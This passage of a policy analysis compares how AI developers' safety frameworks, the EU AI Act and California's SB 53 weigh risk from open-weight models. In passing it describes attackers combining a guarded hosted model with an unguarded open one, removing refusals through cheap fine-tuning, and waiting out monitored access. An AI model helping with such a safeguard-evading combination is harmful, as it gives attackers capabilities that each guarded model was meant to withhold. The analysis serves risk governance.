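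Anthropic's July version recommends that developers make a strong argument that their products will not make users significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That wording is broad enough to include a user who also has an open-weight model, but the policy doesn't specifically require developers to consider this case. In September, OpenAI was still applying the framework described in its January statement.

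Meta's test would cover some combinations. If an attack needs both model A and model B, removing either one would prevent it, so both could count as critical. But if three hosted models could each do A's part, the attack would be possible without A, and A would pass. The second case is more likely, because several companies usually have models of similar ability.

The omission matters more because the competitor clauses treat a rival's unguarded model as a reason a company's own safeguards do less good. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, the unguarded model made the guarded one useful to an attacker. A rival's release can therefore be a reason for a company to be more careful about who gets its own model's full abilities, and none of the four frameworks clearly provides for that.

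### Thinking Machines' release rule

Thinking Machines bases its approach on two questions. The first, "Is the model safe?", covers which harmful tasks a model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The second, "Is the ecosystem ready?", covers defense, including whether organizations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have developed ways to strengthen defenses with AI on a large scale.

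Asking the second question could address risk creep. In the example of 20 releases, the risk grew when defenses didn't change and fell slightly when they improved at the same pace. A comparison with other models can't distinguish these cases, but a good measure of defenses could. Asking this question also means that a company that withholds a model might still publish the weights later, once defenses have improved.

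For Inkling, the company relied mainly on the first question and a post-AI baseline. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to act on it, other harmful requests, and misuse when the model had tools. It also paired harmful requests with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models. The company considers not advancing dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", so it also weighed ease of use.

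Its published reasoning gives no comparable measurement of how ready defenders were, and relies heavily on the presence of similar open-weight models instead. This is reasonable for a model that trailed the strongest open-weight ones, but it supports only the conclusion that Inkling would not increase the risk much. Defenses could still have been inadequate against the models already available.

For future models, the company describes stages of access that would improve defenses and produce evidence. Defenders could use a model early to find weaknesses, then fine-tune it to build tools that detect attacks. Vetted researchers could study its internal workings. The public could use a monitored version, which would reveal some patterns of misuse before the company decided whether to publish the weights.

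The company acknowledges that, under this plan, each group that gets access to build defenses also adds people who could misuse the model. Little misuse during monitored access may also be weak evidence about what happens later, because attackers who expect the weights to become public soon have a good reason to wait until nobody is monitoring them.

Thinking Machines has not settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, how much uncertainty is acceptable, or what should stop the process. It plans to publish more detailed criteria. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what result would lead it to keep a model's weights private.

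*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that there are still no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models and argues that these models need a different margin of safety. To set that margin, it proposes considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could withstand the harm. This assessment covers both the tested user and the wider setting, but an assessor still has to decide how much weight to give each.

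### What the European law counts

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the original developer through the companies that build on its model to the people who use the results. The definition does not require an assessor to subtract the risk that other models already pose.

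The Act does compare models with each other, but for a different purpose. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is useful because a purely relative test could miss a model that is dangerous but no longer among the best.

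The law's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, is more specific about what to consider. Its list of possible sources of risk includes tools, interactions with other AI models, the removal of guardrails, and the number, ability and motivation of people who might misuse a model. As written, the code is closer to an ecosystem-wide assessment than any of the four company frameworks. Like the UK regulator's test for anonymous data, it includes resources that the publisher doesn't control.

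Commitment 6 of the code, which concerns protecting weights from theft and tampering, does use a competitor's model as the baseline. It exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because guarding weights closely does little good if thieves can get a better model for free. But every strong open release makes more models exempt, and the exemption works well only if the weaker model has no special ability that would complement the stronger one. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether the Act also allows such comparisons for safeguards against misuse.

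A company that never signed the code can thus relax the code's requirements for companies that did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories as of December 2025. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Meta are not on its list.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations of further training.

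This spares small companies from having to assess a customized model as if they had built it from scratch. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how the modification affects risk. Removing refusals takes very little training, and most people who publish models with refusals removed probably use a tiny fraction of the computing limit. So the original developer has to anticipate these changes, while the people who make them mostly have no duties under this part of the law.

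### What the California law counts

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model, but its definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the framework has to address.

The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if the model materially contributes in one of a few ways. These include giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which people approved the main stages, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, might not qualify however much damage it did. Yet a model that helps skilled people carry out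 attacks may be as dangerous as one that acts alone.

The law excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A developer need not count an explanation that is also in a textbook, but must count one that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot. For information, the law therefore uses something close to a pre-AI baseline, and developers can't excuse a model's dangerous answers by pointing out that earlier models gave the same ones. This baseline may become harder to apply over time, as people copy what models have written onto ordinary websites.

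OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets both laws, uses "systemic" for risks that either law covers. This is simpler than keeping two lists, but the laws cover different risks. A danger that California excludes because the information is public may still be a systemic risk in Europe, so a developer that wants one process for both has to apply the wider definition in each case.

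SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If the model did materially contribute, the harm can count even if another program or model was also needed to cause it, so a developer can't dismiss a danger merely because its own model would be harmless alone.

The law doesn't define a material contribution, and it will be hard to judge what counts as one for the kind of model pair that Jones and colleagues studied. Suppose someone used such a pair to build software for an attack on a power grid. The hosted model's developer could point out that every answer the model gave was harmless. But the weaker model in the study's best-known pair almost always failed without the hosted one, so it would be hard to call the hosted model's contribution immaterial.
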